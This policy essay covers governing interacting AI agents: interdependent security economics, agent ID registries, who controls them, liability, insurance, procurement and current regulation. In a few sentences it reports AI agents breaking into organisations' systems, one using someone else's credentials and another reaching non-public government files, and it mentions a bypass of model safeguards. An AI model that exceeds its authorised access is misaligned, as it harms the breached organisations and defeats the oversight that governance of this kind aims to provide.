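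No one can order a general halt. A failure that spreads across several platforms needs a joint response, which nobody has organised. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business to stop such a failure from spreading.

Restrictions are hardest to enforce on openly released models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and the developer can't recall them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that rules for AI companies are hard to apply to such models. Denying someone access to the best commercial models also may not limit them much. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

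Cloud companies could watch for suspicious use by customers who rent their computers. Goemans and colleagues consider this possible in principle but doubt it would be legally and commercially viable on the necessary scale. It would also miss anyone using their own hardware.

### Why companies underinvest in protection

Operators underspend on protection when others bear part of the damage. Connections between companies give them another reason to underspend, which Kunreuther and Heal (2003) called interdependent security. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies their idea to AI agents.

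Suppose two neighbouring grid companies connect their agents. An unprotected company has a 40% chance each year of an intrusion that costs it $10 million. Half of these intrusions spread, so an unprotected company also exposes its neighbour to a 20% risk. Protection costs $3.5 million a year and stops direct intrusions but not those that come through the neighbour. If a second intrusion in the same year adds no further cost, each company can expect to pay:

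| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Company protected | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Company unprotected | $4.0 million | $5.2 million |

If the neighbour pays for protection, the company should pay as well. If the neighbour doesn't, protection reduces the company's risk from 52% to 20%, which saves an expected $3.2 million but costs $3.5 million. Both companies may therefore stay unprotected, with an expected loss of $5.2 million each, although each would be better off if both paid the $3.5 million.

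A promise might be enough to solve this, since neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. If protection cost $4.5 million, a promise would no longer be enough, because each company would save money by dropping its own protection, whatever the other did. Yet both would be better off if something forced them to pay.

Larger groups are more fragile. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of leaving a serious gap, and the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A scheme that fails whenever one member is careless will fail often in a large group, unless it limits how far a failure can spread from that member.

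Sometimes agents that are each careful cause a problem together. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as retail energy, in which agents choose suppliers for households. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. It raises its price to cope with the demand, so they all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Each agent has served its household well, and each supplier sees only its own customers join and leave, so the problem is visible only from outside. A compulsory delay before each switch would dampen the cycle, but only someone with authority over the whole market could impose it.

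### Identifiers and registries

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents to link actions to the people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. Governments have taken up agent identifiers more readily than the rest of the proposal.

Estonia announced in June 2026 that it would be the first country to give agents personal ID numbers, so that people could use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity (Stan, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, 2026). The plan originally covered companies and allowed several agents per person. By October the government had narrowed it to one agent per person, and experts were warning that it could create security risks and miss its goals (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026).

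Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that China's first national standard for connecting AI agents includes a unified identity system.

Singapore is testing whether the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also identify AI agents. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reports that the government is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google, and will use the results to decide whether it needs a national registry. In October 2026 the four companies demonstrated a way to verify agents during transactions across separate platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*.

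An identifier doesn't show what an agent may do. At a seminar in November 2026, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems answer the questions that a government service should ask, as Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports:

| Question | Existing systems |
|---|---|
| Who approved this action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
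| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Is this particular action within the agent's authority? | Still to be built |

The last question matters most for a request to disconnect a power line. The ITU has set up a group to work on that question.

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agent registries with the tracking system in which ships broadcast who they are and where they are going, which helps others avoid them. The comparison supports registering agents that cooperate. It is weaker for agents that don't, since a ship is expensive and easy to see, while anyone can copy an agent in seconds. An agent that breaks in with someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's did in July, has no reason to present its own identifier.

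### Who controls the register?

If marketplaces admit only registered agents, whoever runs the register decides who can do business there. An operator that also sells agents could approve its own products in a day and a rival's in six months, or withdraw a rival's identifier during a dispute. Reid and colleagues note that identity systems are vulnerable to vendor lock-in. Reputation scores can also entrench the leading agents, because well-rated agents attract more business and therefore more ratings.

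An independent operator with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. So would several competing registers, but a careless owner could go to the most lenient one. A government register avoids the commercial conflict of interest, although it may give officials and anyone who breaks into it a list of who owns which agents.

Control over access can have large effects even when no one intends harm. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a reported bypass of their safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

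Anthropic and Google no longer own outright the protocol standards they created, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, now houses both. This makes it harder for one company to write the rules to suit itself, though the companies that contribute most of the engineers probably still have the most influence.

The foundation can make a recommendation mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard, but it can't force anyone to adopt the standard. Companies may also implement the same standard differently. Reid and colleagues find that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

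### Liability, insurance and procurement

Liability makes a company pay for harm its agents cause, which gives it a reason to restrict them whether or not a regulator is watching. It works only if the victim can trace the harm to the company. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the breach. If victims trace only one breach in three, and each breach causes $3 million of damage, the developer pays an average of $1 million per breach. Courts would have to award triple damages to restore the full incentive.

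Even a complete record may not show who was at fault, because harm can result from many steps that were each reasonable. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that common methods of dividing responsibility among agents assume honest participants, while a malicious agent can disguise its part. One answer is to assign responsibility to particular roles in advance, as Reid and colleagues suggest doing within a single organisation. If a law did the same, the grid operator might be liable for any switching error, and could then try to recover the money from whoever supplied the bad forecast.

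Insurers could charge less to companies that isolate their agents, but they need data on failures to set the price. Public databases mostly record failures that made the news, and companies have little reason to report the rest.

Insurance is even harder to price when companies share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year. If the companies all use the same model and it has a hidden flaw, the insurer might receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but 1,000 simultaneous claims could bankrupt the insurer.

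Buyers can enforce restrictions through procurement without a new law. A grid operator can refuse to buy agents that lack individual credentials or a tested shutdown procedure, and a government can set the same requirements for all its agencies. Biometric Update reports that Singapore is building shared infrastructure with common guardrails for its public-sector agents. A buyer's conditions bind only suppliers that want its business, and small suppliers may struggle to meet them.

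The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo published in September 2026, combines these measures. It came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and sets out five areas for action:

- Identify: standard agent IDs, model registries and ways to trace responsibility.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict and collusion.
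- Monitor: continuous monitoring and automatic containment.
- Report: incident reporting that catches problems before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and procurement standards.

Automatic containment is probably the hardest of these to extend to the open internet, because someone would need the authority to stop other people's agents.

### What the rules require

Some existing rules are binding, but most of those that deal directly with groups of agents are voluntary:

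| Rule or framework | Force | Main requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Risk management for the most capable general-purpose models, and later for high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers |
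| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| NIST's control overlays | Voluntary guidance | Security controls for particular uses of AI, including groups of agents |
| Singapore's agent framework, January 2026 | Guidance | Limits on risk before deployment, human accountability and technical controls |

None of these prescribes which messages one company's agents may exchange with another's. The closest the EU has come is its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz describe as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the Act.

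The Act's duties for high-risk systems include logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. AI used as a safety component in electricity supply counts as high-risk, so the December 2027 date would probably apply to the grid's switching agent. The duties apply to individual systems and the companies that provide or use them. It is less clear who would answer for a failure caused by interactions between several companies' agents.

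In the United States, NIST proposed its overlays in August 2025 as adaptations of its general catalogue of security controls, and it has begun work on standards for agent identity and security. The federal process under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, according to Biometric Update. Six technology companies signed the White House accord, but nobody can enforce it in court. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are voluntary as well.

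The incidents of 2026 have led to investigations as well as guidance. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters in September, and Senator Josh Hawley opened another into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. After an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics website in Australia, a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data, Biometric Update reports.

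The agents in these cases were still in testing, so rules that begin when a company releases a product would not have covered them. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in November for duties that start earlier. Under his proposal, the developer of a model with serious cyber abilities would not need a licence, but would have to notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access.

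### The case against mandatory rules

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Goemans and colleagues, who favour broader governance, concede that requirements on companies can turn into box-ticking and that licensing may protect established firms from competition. They also describe the objection that acting too early would spread resources thinly and produce a patchwork of overlapping schemes. They answer that governments should prepare the mechanisms now, because waiting for existing ones to fail would leave everyone unprepared.

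Compulsory rules fall mainly on companies that regulators can find. If the rules make commercial agents slow and expensive, some users may move to open models on their own computers, where nobody enforces the rules. A mandatory message format could also lock a whole industry into a mistake, such as a missing field for equipment warnings.

Voluntary schemes have the opposite weakness, since the companies that most need restricting can decline to join. In the example of the two grid companies, voluntary agreement works when protection costs $3.5 million but fails at $4.5 million. Singapore's government is taking a middle course, letting industry find out what works and adding common standards where companies can't fill a gap themselves.

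That approach takes time, and Reid and colleagues warn that shared identity systems and circuit breakers will be expensive or impossible to add once large numbers of agents are running. A duty to report incidents, which a government can revise later, is therefore easier to justify early than a single compulsory register for all agents.
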